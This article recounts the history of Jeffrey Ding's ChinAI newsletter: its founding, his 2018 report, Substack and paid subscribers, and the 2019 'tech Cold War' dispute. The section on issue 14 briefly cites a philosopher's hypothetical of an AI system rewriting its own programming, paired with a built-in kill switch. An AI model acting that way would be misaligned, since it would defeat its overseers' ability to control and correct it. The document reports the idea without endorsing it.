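# The ChinAI Newsletter: Its Founding in 2018 and Its History under Jeffrey Ding

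## How the newsletter began at Oxford in 2018

ChinAI is an English-language newsletter of translated Chinese writing on artificial intelligence (AI). Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, started it in 2018 as a graduate student at the University of Oxford and still writes it, now as an assistant professor at George Washington University. In a typical issue, he links to an English translation of a Chinese article, blog post or government white paper and says what he found interesting in it. Issue numbers in the archive of Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter* had passed 360 by mid-2026. Ding also contributed to a separate project called ChinAI, run by the think tank MacroPolo. MacroPolo's *What's Next* describes that project as a set of digital interactives on China's data, talent, companies and government plan.

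Ding came to Iowa City from Shanghai at the age of three, when his parents went to graduate school at the University of Iowa. They made him go to Chinese school for three hours every weekend in a "dusty apartment basement", and he later majored in Chinese at the same university. He then went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship for a master's degree in international relations. A new research group there wanted interns in AI policy and listed "Chinese language expertise preferred" among the qualifications. He applied, and the group took him on to write a report about China. Ding gave this account in 2021 on a McKinsey Global Institute podcast, *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*.

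The group was the Governance of AI Program (GovAI), a small team within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Ding became its China lead. Dafoe's *GovAI Annual Report 2018* lists five full-time researchers, a network of affiliates, and funding from the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. By the end of that year, the group had renamed itself the Center for the Governance of AI to signal its growth. Most of its work was not specifically about China. Its researchers wrote about malicious uses of AI, surveyed machine-learning experts on when machines would outperform people, and asked what policy should look like if AI became far more capable than humans.

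### The report on China's AI plans

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan called for China to match the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set targets for the gross output of the "core" AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) compared the 2020 target with a market researcher's estimate of 15 billion yuan for 2017, which implied a tenfold increase in three years. He wrote that China's pursuit of AI had arguably been "the story" of the past year, and he intended the report to correct how people described it.

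"Deciphering China's AI Dream" came out in March 2018 and has four parts. "Context" compares China's AI plan with the country's earlier science plans and with other countries' AI strategies. "Components" describes what the Chinese state and Chinese companies were doing about chips, data, research and the commercial AI sector. "Capabilities" assesses how far they had got. "Consequences" discusses AI safety, military power, economic growth and the use of AI in governing society. Ding disputes one common belief in each part.

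Ding disputed the claim that Chinese AI planning started with the State Council. The city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council's plan, and the practice of naming "megaprojects" for state funding dates to a 2006 science plan. He also disputed the claim that the whole effort runs from the top down, citing a turf fight between government agencies. An earlier implementation plan had given four agencies the job of advancing the AI industry. The State Council then proposed an office under just one of them, the Ministry of Science and Technology, but by the time the office opened, 15 agencies were involved. Ding also rejected the idea that nobody in China discussed the ethics or safety of AI, a subject the newsletter soon returned to.

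The remaining belief was that China was winning an AI arms race. Ding responded with the AI Potential Index, which estimates a country's share of the world's AI capabilities on a scale from 0 to 100. He split AI development into four drivers and found one to three measures for each, all expressed as shares of a world total. He averaged the measures within each driver, then averaged the four results with equal weights.

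| Driver | Measures (share of world total) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production (2015); financing for makers of FPGAs, a type of reprogrammable chip (2017) | 4% and 7.6%, average 5.8 | 50% and 42.4%, average 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users (2016) | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts (2017 report); presentations at AAAI, a leading AI conference (2015) | 13.1% and 20.5%, average 16.8 | 26.2% and 48.4%, average 37.3 |
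| Commercial sector | AI companies (2017); investment in AI companies (2012 to 2016); equity funding for AI startups (2017) | 23%, 6.6% and 48%, average 25.9 | 42%, 43.4% and 38%, average 41.1 |
| **Index** | Average of the four drivers | **17** | **33** |

China scored about half as high as the United States and led only in data. Ding called this a first cut and told readers to look more at the relative sizes than the exact scores. Some of the inputs were shaky. For investment, he used a figure that gave China 6.6% of the world total, but he also cited a report by the data firm IT Juzi and the Chinese internet company Tencent that gave China 33% and the United States 51%. With those figures, China's score rises to about 19 and the American score stays at about 33, so the United States still ranks ahead, at least with this choice of drivers.

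Ding also used the index to test an argument from Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the search company Baidu, that China would come out ahead because data matters more than anything else. Suppose data counts *w* times as much as each of the other drivers. China's other three averages add up to 48.5 and America's to 124.6, so the two countries tie when 20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6, which gives a *w* of about 5.2. Ding calculated it a little differently and reported that data would have to matter "over four times" as much. The calculation is useful because anyone who agrees with Lu now has to defend a specific and rather large number.

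The report quickly attracted readers. Dafoe wrote that dozens of outlets cited it, including *The Washington Post* and Bloomberg. The Future of Humanity Institute quotes Ding's hope that the report could "serve as a foundational document" for later work.

### From ten emails to a numbered newsletter

The newsletter grew out of Ding's reading for the report. He had come across a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. Few Western analysts had looked at such texts. Ding told the McKinsey Global Institute that he began translating chapters and emailing them to about ten friends and colleagues. They liked the translations, so he kept sending them every week, and the emails eventually became a newsletter.

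The first issue probably appeared between the last days of February and the end of March 2018. Ding (2026), in *ChinAI #352*, dates issue 10 to May 2018, and he described the newsletter as weekly in its early issues, so issue 1 would have come out about nine weeks earlier. The emails cannot have started before November 2017, when the Tencent book appeared. The estimate also fits with Ding publishing lessons from "a year" of translating in April 2019 and marking "Year 8 of ChinAI" on 6 April 2026.

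March 2018 is the best guess for when the newsletter began, though February is possible. Issue 10 came out in May 2018, and counting back a week per issue gives a start in March, or earlier if Ding skipped any weeks before then. According to The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019), he had put out 48 issues by 10 April 2019. At one a week, that would give a start in mid-May 2018, but issue 10 was already out that month, so he must have skipped some weeks afterwards.

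The report came out in the same month, and it is not certain which came first. Ding had begun translating before both. In the report's footnotes, he offers his translations of the Tencent book "upon request", which would be odd if he already had a public place to put them. This suggests that he wrote the footnotes before the newsletter formally existed, though the first issue could still have gone out before the report. All of this happened before the newsletter moved to the publishing platform Substack.

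### The language asymmetry

According to the notes to FYI Podcast's *Artificial Intelligence in China with Jeffrey Ding* (2019), Ding started the newsletter because of what he calls a language asymmetry. Chinese AI researchers know what the English-speaking world is doing, but English speakers mostly don't know what China is doing. TechNode's *China Tech Talk 76 US vs China AI asymmetries with Jeffrey Ding* (2019) credits Andrew Ng, a former chief scientist at Baidu, with making the same point years earlier.

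In an April 2019 article in *MIT Technology Review*, Ding listed this asymmetry first among five takeaways from his first year. Most Chinese researchers could read English, he wrote, and Chinese outlets translated nearly all major Western research at once. A longer version, *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* (Ding, 2019), attributes this speed to China's crowded and competitive science and technology press, which includes outlets such as Leiphone and jiqizhixin. A result from the AI companies DeepMind or OpenAI, or an op-ed by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, appeared in Chinese within a day or two, but there was no comparable translation of Chinese work into English.

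Ding supports this with examples but no counts. Michael Chui, who interviewed him for the McKinsey Global Institute, had seen the same thing. He said the institute's English reports turn up on the Chinese social network Weibo well before it can finish an official translation. Ding answered that the asymmetry was "the whole bet behind the newsletter", and that once it was gone there would be no use for him. He thought it was already shrinking a little, because other groups had begun to translate. One of them was DigiChina, then a project of the think tank New America, which had built on ChinAI's work in the newsletter's first year. ChinAI had published a partial translation of a lecture on AI to the Standing Committee of China's legislature. The translators finished it, and DigiChina published the whole text in November 2018 as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition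 and Policy* (Tan, 2018).

If the bet was right, English-speaking readers would have been making mistakes that Chinese readers could have corrected. Ding's best example is the strength of China's big technology companies. English headlines reported that they were outspending Silicon Valley on AI. Meanwhile, Li Guofei, who is well known among Chinese investors, had interviewed people inside Tencent and written an essay about what he heard. Ding reports from the essay that Tencent's customer data was scattered across departments that treated it as "private property". The department that ran the advertising algorithms for WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, had no access to the WeChat team's data. Engineers who worked only on improving algorithms were "pitifully few". Ding also cites an article from the Chinese site Huxiu arguing that only two of the country's four technology giants, Baidu and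 Huawei, were really doing AI.

This evidence also weakens the index in Ding's own report, which used the number of mobile phone users as a proxy for a country's data because he could not find a figure for America's share of the world's data. If Tencent could not combine its own users' data, the number of phone users overstates how much data China could use. By 2021 Ding had more or less abandoned the measure. He told the McKinsey Global Institute that data is always specific to an application, and that having the most phone users does not help with self-driving cars.

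Another of the five takeaways was that Chinese and American AI had developed together. Ding's example was Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, Microsoft's largest research centre outside its headquarters. It had trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns in 20 years, more than 500 of whom now worked at large Chinese technology companies, and its researchers still produced work that Microsoft used. Ding asked what it even means to call such a place American or Chinese. The China Project accepted this history but doubted that the collaboration would last through 2019. The US Commerce Department was considering export controls on emerging technologies, and on the day the China Project's article appeared, the *Financial Times* reported that researchers at the Beijing centre had written three papers with a Chinese military university. The objection is fair, but Ding's claim was mostly about the collaboration's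 past.

### Two early issues

The other two takeaways, on surveillance and on ethics, go back to issues from the newsletter's first months.

In *ChinAI Newsletter #11*, Ding looked at companies helping to expand the police apparatus in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. The issue focuses on an August 2017 security fair in Urumqi, the regional capital. One translated article links the fair to the "Silk Road Economic Belt", China's programme of trade links across Eurasia, and presents it as a place to sell security technology to Central Asia. The regional police held a forum on AI and video data at the fair, where Megvii, a facial recognition startup worth $1 billion, drew a lot of attention. Ding wrote that Megvii was now "apparently" an official technical support unit of a police video laboratory in Xinjiang. In another article, the product strategy director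 of Bitmain, a chip company best known for bitcoin mining, described Xinjiang as a fulcrum of strategy along China's land borders.

Ding's additions were short. He gave the Chinese for "long-term peace and stability" (长治久安), a political phrase that both companies' coverage used about Xinjiang. He explained that Bitmain had just released a chip to compete with Google's. He also linked to the Uyghur Human Rights Project, which argued that Xinjiang had become a testing ground for the Chinese security state, and warned that it is hard to tell what really happens at trade shows.

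That warning matters because a sales event is better evidence of what a company wants to sell, and to whom, than of what its product does once the police have it. A year later Ding was firmer about the connection, naming Megvii and its rival SenseTime as participants in the effort to "securitize" Xinjiang. He also noted that security companies were the largest group in one consultancy's list of China's top 100 AI firms. But he added that the accuracy of facial recognition, the price of cameras and the available computing power all limited how far anyone could track people continuously in real time.

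Three issues later, Ding devoted all of *ChinAI Newsletter #14* to a long essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The issue's title, "The Bostrom of China?", compares Zhao to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Zhao has four worries about the near term. He describes a paradox about self-driving cars, which he distinguishes from the trolley problem about whom a runaway vehicle should hit. He expects unemployment, and argues that Marx failed to foresee high technology. He also thinks people will become alienated from one another, and he fears AI weapons.

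Zhao regards superintelligence as a threat to human existence, and he sets out conditions for surviving it. Humanity would need practically unlimited energy, for example from very efficient solar power, so that people and machines do not compete for resources. Engineers would need to build in a kind of bomb that destroys an AI system if it tries to rewrite its own programming. The world would also need a new politics, and he proposes his own version of *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an old Chinese idea of a single political order for the whole world.

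Ding summarized Zhao's essay without saying whether he thought any of it would work. He admitted that he had never heard of Zhao until a friend passed the essay along, so he had asked a professor of political philosophy whether Zhao was worth reading. The professor replied that Zhao was "very influential and insightful". The issue's purpose, Ding wrote, was to dispel "once and for all" the "fiction" that nobody in China was discussing AI ethics.

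This was the same belief that he had disputed in the report, and one serious essay is enough to disprove a claim that absolute. It is harder to tell how much discussion there was and how much it mattered. The report's own figures are low. Of more than 150 people at a 2017 conference on beneficial AI in Asilomar, California, one worked at a Chinese institution, as did three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons. But these figures measure contact with Western organisations, so a debate in Chinese might not show up in them. Ding found some of that debate at a seminar in November 2017, where the dean of Tsinghua University's law school said that people should embrace AI and not worry about it excessively, while the head of a Beijing institute for communication law wanted scholars to deal with the legal problems before they arose.

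By 2019 Ding had more evidence, and he had extended his argument to privacy. He wrote that it was "absolutely dehumanizing" to say that Chinese people don't care about privacy. A Chinese research centre had rated 1,550 websites and apps on how openly they explained their privacy policies, and Tencent had asked a ministry to intervene against Huawei over user data from one of its phones. On the dangers of advanced AI, he could now cite a computer scientist as well as the philosopher. Zhihua Zhou, who runs a large laboratory at Nanjing University, had argued in an article for the China Computer Federation that researchers should stay away from human-level AI even if it is possible.

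## Substack and a newsletter that readers may pay for but need not

Ding's first translations went to about ten people. By June 2019 he had more than 4,000 subscribers, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and had invited him to testify. That month he asked his readers what they would think of paying. Seven years later some of them do, though almost everything they get is also free to everyone else.

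### The move to Substack

Substack started in 2017. It gave writers a mailing list, a web page for each post and a way to charge for subscriptions, and it took 10% of what readers paid. Writers who charged nothing could use it for free.

When Ding moved to Substack is unclear. Substack now hosts his issues from 2018, but writers can import old posts, so he may have first sent those issues some other way. By the middle of that year, he was certainly doing more than emailing friends. In *Companies involved in expanding China's public security apparatus in Xinjiang*, he linked to a sign-up page and an archive, and asked anyone who was missing issues to check their spam folder, but he didn't name the service he was using. He used the same standard introduction three issues later, in *The Bostrom of China?*. That issue's web address contains its whole title, while some later addresses are much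 shorter. The difference might come from importing, or Substack might have changed how it makes addresses.

Ding moved the newsletter to Substack sometime between its first issues in early 2018 and late 2019, when readers were already paying. He had probably moved by June 2019, when he talked about "adding" paid subscriptions, which suggests his platform already offered them.

### The proposal to take tips

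Ding set out the plan in *My Challenge to Bill Bishop and the Gatekeepers* (issue 54), where he suggested a subscription of $16 a month. Every issue would stay open to everyone, and people who paid would get no exclusive content, only a "warm fuzzy feeling". The money would support his work and that of contributors who had been volunteering. He planned to give 10% of it to GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities based on evidence of what they achieve. He admitted that "no market research went into this" and asked for advice, including on whether people could claim the cost as a business expense.

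One of Ding's two reasons for asking for tips instead of charging for access was that free newsletters help to maintain a public commons, where everyone can deliberate over the issues of the day. This fits his original aim of correcting a language asymmetry, since a paywall would have shut out English speakers who did not pay. Ding himself had stopped subscribing to Sinocism, Bill Bishop's newsletter about China, after it began to charge, so when he criticised Bishop in the same issue of ChinAI, he drew on tweets and on the free newsletter that Bishop wrote for the news site Axios.

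The other reason was that tipping online writers is very common in China, and Ding thought the custom suited a newsletter about Chinese digital media. The resemblance is fairly loose, since a reader on WeChat can send an author a small sum after enjoying an article, while a ChinAI subscriber signs up to pay regularly for issues Ding hasn't written yet. By the end of the year he was calling it, more accurately, a "Guardian/Wikipedia-style tipping model", after the British newspaper and the online encyclopedia, which both ask readers for money while leaving their articles open.

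The weakness of such a model is that readers who pay nothing get the same issue on the same day, so the newsletter depends on people willing to cover the cost for everyone else.

### The first hundred paying readers

In issue 73, *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019*, Ding (2019) told readers that more than 100 people were willing to pay by late 2019. He wrote that everyone would get the same content, and that money from those who could pay would help keep it open to all and pay contributors. He didn't give a price or mention GiveWell, either there or in his appeals for subscribers in issues from 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026. The $16 price and the 10% donation are therefore known only as proposals.

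Ding also explained that he needed contributors because severe neck pain in 2018 had made him realise he "couldn't churn out 10,000 word translations every week anymore". The pain may also explain why he skipped seven to eleven weeks after issue 10 in the newsletter's first year. By June 2019 he was describing his translations as "(sometimes) weekly".

Some of the articles were long. In issue 54 he and his helpers finished translating an 18-page Chinese investigation of face-scan payments, which they had begun five issues earlier. Its reporter had tested 12 phones and found that four let someone pay through Alipay by scanning a face with its eyes closed. One man's roommate had used this method to empty the man's account while he slept.

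After getting help, Ding kept publishing at almost the same rate as in the first year, but the amount of translating he did himself changed. The podcast directory Pod Engine dates his narration of issue 377 to 12 October 2026, which makes 329 issues in the 392 weeks since April 2019, or about five every six weeks.

The subscriptions helped pay for work such as issue 73. For that issue, an anonymous contributor attended the first global conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research body that the city's science commission and a district government had set up in November 2018. About 1,500 people came. The contributor took notes and translated extracts from the speeches and slides, which Ding could not easily have done from Oxford.

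The contributor thought local governments were making "immense efforts" to carry out the national AI plan. BAAI meant to fund 300 AI scholars over three years, at about $71,000 a year. Another state-backed institute, the Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen, was building Chinese alternatives to American software, including a code-hosting site in case the United States cut off access to GitHub. The contributor doubted this would work because researchers want to use the same tools as their collaborators, which makes it hard for new tools to displace established ones.

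In his own comments, Ding was harder on BAAI than the contributor had been. The academy's dean had said that it released the world's largest dataset for object detection (finding and labelling things in images). Ding looked up the paper and found that it came from Megvii, the facial recognition company, with BAAI as one of three funders. His "cynical take" was that the academy's technical contribution was mostly public relations, though he thought its work on AI ethics was good. He found the Shenzhen lab more interesting because it offered access to computing power. It had a cluster of 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second) and expected to build one ten times as large the next year. But he warned that such totals can mislead when they add up separate machines in different places, as seemed to be the case here.

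### Small extras for people who pay

In the same issue, Ding offered paying subscribers an "extra incentive," a library document that grouped all of ChinAI's translations by category. This was slightly at odds with his promise that everyone gets the same content, although the translations themselves remained free and an index arguably isn't the exclusive content he had ruled out in June. The index saves researchers time, but Ding also gives everyone a searchable archive that serves much the same purpose.

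Paid subscribers later gained somewhat more say over what everybody reads. In some issues Ding previews ten Chinese articles, and readers vote on which one he should feature the following week. *Around the Horn (21st episode)* noted in 2025 that votes from paid subscribers "count a little more", and *Around the Horn (26th episode)* kept the rule in 2026. Ding doesn't say how much more in either issue, but if only a few dozen people vote, even a modest bonus could change the winner. He has kept the promise of equal access, since non-payers still get the winning translation in full.

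### How many people read it and how many pay

Ding announced in *Year 4 of ChinAI (10k readers)* (2022) that the newsletter had passed 10,000 subscribers, of whom more than 180 paid. USCC's *Jeffrey Ding Bio* (2023) puts the total at 12,000. An undated biography from the online magazine ChinaFile uses nearly the same words but puts it above 14,000, so it is probably later. These figures most likely all come from Ding, since people usually supply their own biographies. The only source for 2026 is a listing in Reletter, a directory of newsletters, which credits Ding with "hundreds of paid subscribers".

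| Date | All subscribers | Paying subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | More than 4,000 | None yet |
| Late 2019 | No figure | More than 100 |
| 2022 | Just over 10,000 | More than 180 |
| February 2023 | More than 12,000 | No figure |
| Undated, probably after February 2023 | More than 14,000 | No figure |
| June 2026 | No figure | "Hundreds" |

In 2022, about 1.8% of subscribers paid (180 out of 10,000). The share in late 2019 was probably no higher than about 2.5%, because 100 people were paying and the newsletter had passed 4,000 subscribers that June. The free readership grew faster than the paying one, which is not surprising since both groups receive the same newsletter.

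If all 180 had paid the $16 a month that Ding first proposed, they would have given $34,560 a year (180 × $16 × 12). Substack's cut and a donation to GiveWell, at 10% each, would have taken $6,912 in total, leaving $27,648 before card fees and contributors' pay. That would buy a good deal of translation but not support a staff. The real figure could be well below this if Ding set a lower price or offered an annual discount.

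Ding had mixed feelings about growth. In the 2022 issue he was pleased to reach a round number, but he said he chose "slow news" and unglamorous topics that would never draw a mass audience. He also thought newsletters with a single dominant voice, often a man's, could do harm if they got too big, because the goal was a wider range of views on Chinese AI. That concern gives him another reason to spend subscribers' money on contributors.

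By March 2024 paid subscriptions had hit "a bit of a lull", Ding wrote in *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* The article he featured that week, from the Chinese edition of the *Financial Times*, had some bearing on why anyone should pay for ChinAI. In it, a professional translator tested Google Translate and ChatGPT on a sentence from a paper's abstract, which said there was "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to speak later. Both programs translated the phrase to mean that evidence existed but had some limits. In an academic paper, she explained, it means that the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion.

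She compared machine translation to McDonald's and expected the best human translators to survive like chefs at three-star restaurants. Ding preferred to think of ChinAI as soup noodles from a hole-in-the-wall shop that the locals swear by. He asked readers to keep reminding him not to get too big, or "the influencers will infiltrate and ruin everything". AI models have become much better since then, so her examples are a poor guide to what they can do now. Readers who pay today are paying more for Ding's choice of what to translate and his comments on it than for the translation.

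### The podcast and the narrations

Ding also tried an interview podcast in autumn 2019. On the first episode he talked to Remco Zwetsloot about AI talent policy. Chartable, a podcast directory, lists Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute as the second guest. Drexler had written a report arguing that superintelligence need not take the form of a single agent with unlimited abilities, and the episode also covered the views of a "prominent Chinese philosopher", presumably Zhao Tingyang. Ding wanted to explore each guest's work in great depth, and he set aside parts of the show for debating the guest and going through footnotes. The last of the three episodes came out that December.

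The company TYPE III AUDIO now narrates Ding's issues on the same podcast feed, and these readings are also free. The directory podm8 lists readings for most weeks in the spring of 2024, and new ones were still coming out in October 2026.

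## The 2019 dispute over a US-China tech Cold War

In June 2019 Ding spent two issues of ChinAI arguing against the phrase "US-China tech Cold War", which journalists and analysts had begun to use. He made his main case in issue 53, citing more than 20 sources. In issue 54 he named the people he blamed for spreading the phrase.

An essay in *MIT Technology Review* (2018) had objected to the Cold War comparison six months before Ding did. It quoted *New York Times* reports of "the opening stages of a new economic Cold War" and argued that the comparison ignored how much the two countries depend on each other and encouraged "policymakers' worst instincts". Ding agreed and added a worry about AI safety.

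### Why Ding rejected the phrase

Ding called the phrase "descriptively inaccurate and prescriptively dangerous". He explained the inaccuracy that August on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019). An arms race needs something to count, he said, such as American and Soviet missiles or, earlier, British and French ironclad warships, and AI has no such unit. He said that countries compete to absorb advances from abroad and use them at home, while companies from different countries keep working together.

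The investigation of face-scan payments in issue 54 covers a fight over the technical standard that is hard to sort into an American side and a Chinese side. Three alliances were competing. The Bank of China and other Chinese banks supported the same alliance as Microsoft, Google and Samsung, while Alibaba's payments affiliate and Tencent each backed a rival standard.

Ding did not deny that the two countries compete. In 80,000 Hours' *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, he expected "competitive dynamics" over specific military uses of AI.

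Ding thought talk of a Cold War was dangerous because it ties technology to "civilizational supremacy", which gives powerful states a reason to cut corners on AI safety. A government that believes it is racing for the survival of its civilisation will accept a higher risk of accidents to finish first. He told the Future of Life Institute about a leaked memo from the US National Security Council that proposed centralising the country's 5G network. One of its justifications was that China was ahead in AI, though the memo never really connected the two. This is decent evidence that officials use fear of China to sell other policies, but it doesn't show anyone neglecting safety, and Ding gave no example of that in issue 54.

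He also gave a hypothetical example of how rivalry can distort a decision, in which a cancer research project would benefit China by 10 points and the United States by 8. An American official who cares only about the lead over China would see a loss of 2 points and reject the project, although Americans would be 8 points better off and many people would survive cancer.

In issue 53, Ding reasoned from a one-in-three chance of nuclear war during the original Cold War that humans would have gone extinct in a third of "reruns of history". He corrected this after readers pointed out that a nuclear war might not kill everyone, and he agreed that the difference mattered, at least to people who study existential risk.

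### The testimony to Congress's China commission

Issue 53 used Ding's own testimony of more than 4,300 words as one of its sources. He had given it on 7 June at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019) hearing, on a panel about competition in AI.

In his testimony, Ding broke down a country's AI capability differently than in his 2018 report, which used four drivers. He looked at scientific and technical inputs and outputs, the layers of the AI industry from basic components such as chips up to finished applications, and the subfields of AI. He concluded that China was not about to overtake the United States, which led in research quality, the industry's lower layers and important subfields.

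Splitting capability up like this helps explain why people disagreed so much about China. Someone who looked at applications, where Chinese companies were strong and visible, could easily conclude that China was ahead overall. Ding told the Future of Life Institute that China was probably second only to the United States, judging by its leading firms, universities and laboratories and the scale of its industry. But a month after the hearing, he repeated to *Fortune* that people exaggerated China's abilities (Vanian, 2019, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*).

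### The challenge to Bill Bishop

Ding's main target in issue 54 was Bill Bishop, whose newsletter Sinocism was required reading for China specialists. Ding had "devoured" it himself as an undergraduate in Iowa. He now thought that it had "hardened ideologically" and that Bishop was marketing the idea of a tech Cold War, and he offered three examples:

- In April 2018 Bishop wrote about the Chinese defence minister's visit to Moscow and said the United States was embarking on "what may end up as a new Cold War with China".
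- Under the words "China foresees new Cold War with U.S.", Bishop quoted Wang Yong, a professor at Peking University. Wang had said that China was preparing for a long battle and also for the "worst-case scenario" of a new cold war.
- On Twitter, Bishop shared a blog post claiming that Chinese texts showed China wanted to "decouple" its economy from America's. The post was about one essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's official journal of ideology. Wang Feng, the editor of the *Financial Times*'s Chinese edition, read the same essay as a warning against decoupling, and so did Ding.

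The second example is the strongest because the headline was wrong in two ways. Wang Yong is only one professor, and preparing for the worst case is different from expecting it. The first example is weak because Bishop wrote "may". The third depends on how to read one essay, although support from the editor of a Chinese-language newspaper helps.

Even if all three were strong, they couldn't show that Sinocism had hardened, as Ding wanted. He had picked them because they supported his point, and none came from Sinocism, to which he no longer subscribed. He would have needed to compare the newsletter's older issues with its newer ones. He more or less admitted this when he said that the question needed more research and suggested a computer analysis of Sinocism's text.

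Ding also wondered why so few China scholars argued with Bishop in public. His "half-baked hypothesis" was that they feared losing the chance of a mention in Sinocism, which he called a "singular gate" to a wider audience. He doubted his own 2018 report would have had as many readers if Bishop had not featured it. That shows how useful a mention was, but not that anyone kept quiet to get one. Scholars might also have agreed with Bishop, or not cared much about the phrase.

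### What Bishop, Triolo and Mozur said

Bishop responded to Ding on Twitter before issue 54 came out. "But what if CCP-led China already thinks it is in a civilizational conflict?" he asked. He said America was not the aggressor, asked why Ding did not criticize the Chinese Communist Party's part in the bad relationship, and added that "a journalist & a researcher" had not caused it.

This objection is serious because, if China's leaders already see a conflict between civilisations, American writers can't end it by choosing a different phrase, and they may leave their readers unprepared. But it doesn't settle whether "Cold War" is accurate, and Chinese leaders who believe in such a conflict might take American use of the term as confirmation. Ding replied only that Bishop might be underestimating his own influence. He offered to publish Bishop's defence in ChinAI or continue the debate elsewhere,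 but Bishop does not seem to have accepted.

The journalist and the researcher were Paul Mozur, who covered Chinese technology for *The New York Times*, and Paul Triolo, who led the technology practice at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. They had joked online about who started the phrase. Triolo called Mozur "the Wozniak" of the meme and gave himself "the Jobs role", after the founders of Apple. Ding was baffled that they seemed "almost giddy". The joke was perhaps in poor taste, but it has no bearing on whether they were right.

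Triolo's colleagues Bremmer and Kupchan (2018) had made a proper argument 18 months earlier in *Global tech cold war*, which ranked the subject third among the year's political risks and described three conflicts. China and the United States were racing to master AI and supercomputing. They were also competing to supply technology to the rest of the world, and a government that buys its security equipment from one side becomes dependent on it for a long time. The third conflict was over the internet, which was fragmenting as countries restricted data flows and tried to rely less on foreign hardware and software. Bremmer and Kupchan regretted this fragmentation because they expected it to create near-monopolies and make computer viruses harder to stop.

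In this dispute, "cold war" mostly means the breakup of a shared system. Ding's examples of cooperation show how much the two countries still shared in 2019, but not that the sharing would last. Eurasia Group was confident that it would not, and wrote in *Checking in on Chinese tech* (2019), published a few weeks after issue 54, that the two governments had reached a trade truce "but the tech cold war is here to stay".

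Later events gave the firm some support, though "tech Cold War" was more accurate as a forecast than as a description of 2019. *US-China tech “Cold War” is on*, published by the firm's media company, GZERO Media, lists the Biden administration's tariffs, export controls, investment blocks and visa limits. But the writer says only that the contest "could acquire Cold War vibes" if the world splits into a Chinese and a Western technology bloc.

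Triolo has since discussed a danger similar to the one that worried Ding. The notes to the Sinica Podcast episode *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* mention a "securitization feedback loop" that deprives people working on trust and safety in both countries of resources.

### "Old white men" and the editors

In issue 53 Ding had asked when the United States would "stop relying on old white men to shape its thinking toward China". Several readers called this racist. Ding noted that all of them were old white men or would be one day. He apologised for the "flippant" line, which he said treated all members of a group as the same. He also said he had ignored more careful work, naming that of Iain Johnston, a scholar of Chinese foreign policy.

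He stood by his underlying complaint. He listed ten people who had sat around Donald Trump's desk to plan a meeting with Xi Jinping, and asked readers what they had in common. A Chinese American in that room, he wrote, might have talked Trump out of saying that "almost every" Chinese student was a spy, and told the other advisers how his own parents came to the country as students.

Ding thought the people who edit and frame writing on China mattered even more, because they decide whom everyone else hears. The news site SupChina (later The China Project) had published a list of 100 Twitter accounts to follow on China. It included 68 men and 36 women, and by Ding's "quick and dirty" count, eight of the ten people with senior editorial jobs were men. SupChina revised its list within about a week. Ding tried to make sure women had written at least two of the four pieces he recommended each week.

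These counts show whose work gets attention, but not that a more varied group of editors would reject the Cold War comparison. The next issue, *A Reader's Inside Look at "Cold War 2" Meme Peddling*, contained some evidence that age mattered more. Its main essay was by Evan Jones, a doctoral student at the University of Maryland who had just been to a conference of Asia specialists in Washington.

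Jones was shocked by how many speakers took it for granted that China and the United States were in an existential struggle. The clearest divide he noticed was between generations. Older participants were more likely to talk about a Cold War, and none of the younger ones he met or heard did so. As an example of how assuming an existential struggle can mislead, he cited Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that Washington mostly saw as an attempt to overtake America. Jones thought the Party needed to upgrade the economy to stay in power and was mainly addressing people at home. He agreed with Ding that Bishop's editorial decisions mattered. This is one person's firsthand account of one conference.

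### Anthropic's two scenarios

The Cold War comparison remained in use after the dispute. The scholars He and Heeks reviewed the literature on an "AI cold war" and reported critics' complaints that the comparison exaggerates China's abilities, promotes the commercial interests of technology firms and defence contractors, and feeds militarisation. Ding made a similar complaint about Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, in May 2026, when he devoted most of issue 360 to it.

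Anthropic had published a policy paper on 14 May, while Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating export controls, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026). In *2028* (2026), Anthropic says that it expects transformative AI by 2028 and that democracies must have the lead when it arrives. It argues that China has talented researchers but too little computing power, and cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

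According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of American ones by smuggling chips, renting foreign data centres and carrying out "distillation attacks", in which a laboratory opens thousands of fake accounts on an American model, collects the model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic thinks that if the United States stops these practices, it could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months and democracies would set the rules for AI. Otherwise, in its view, China would stay level and authoritarian governments would shape those rules, with AI that can automate repression.

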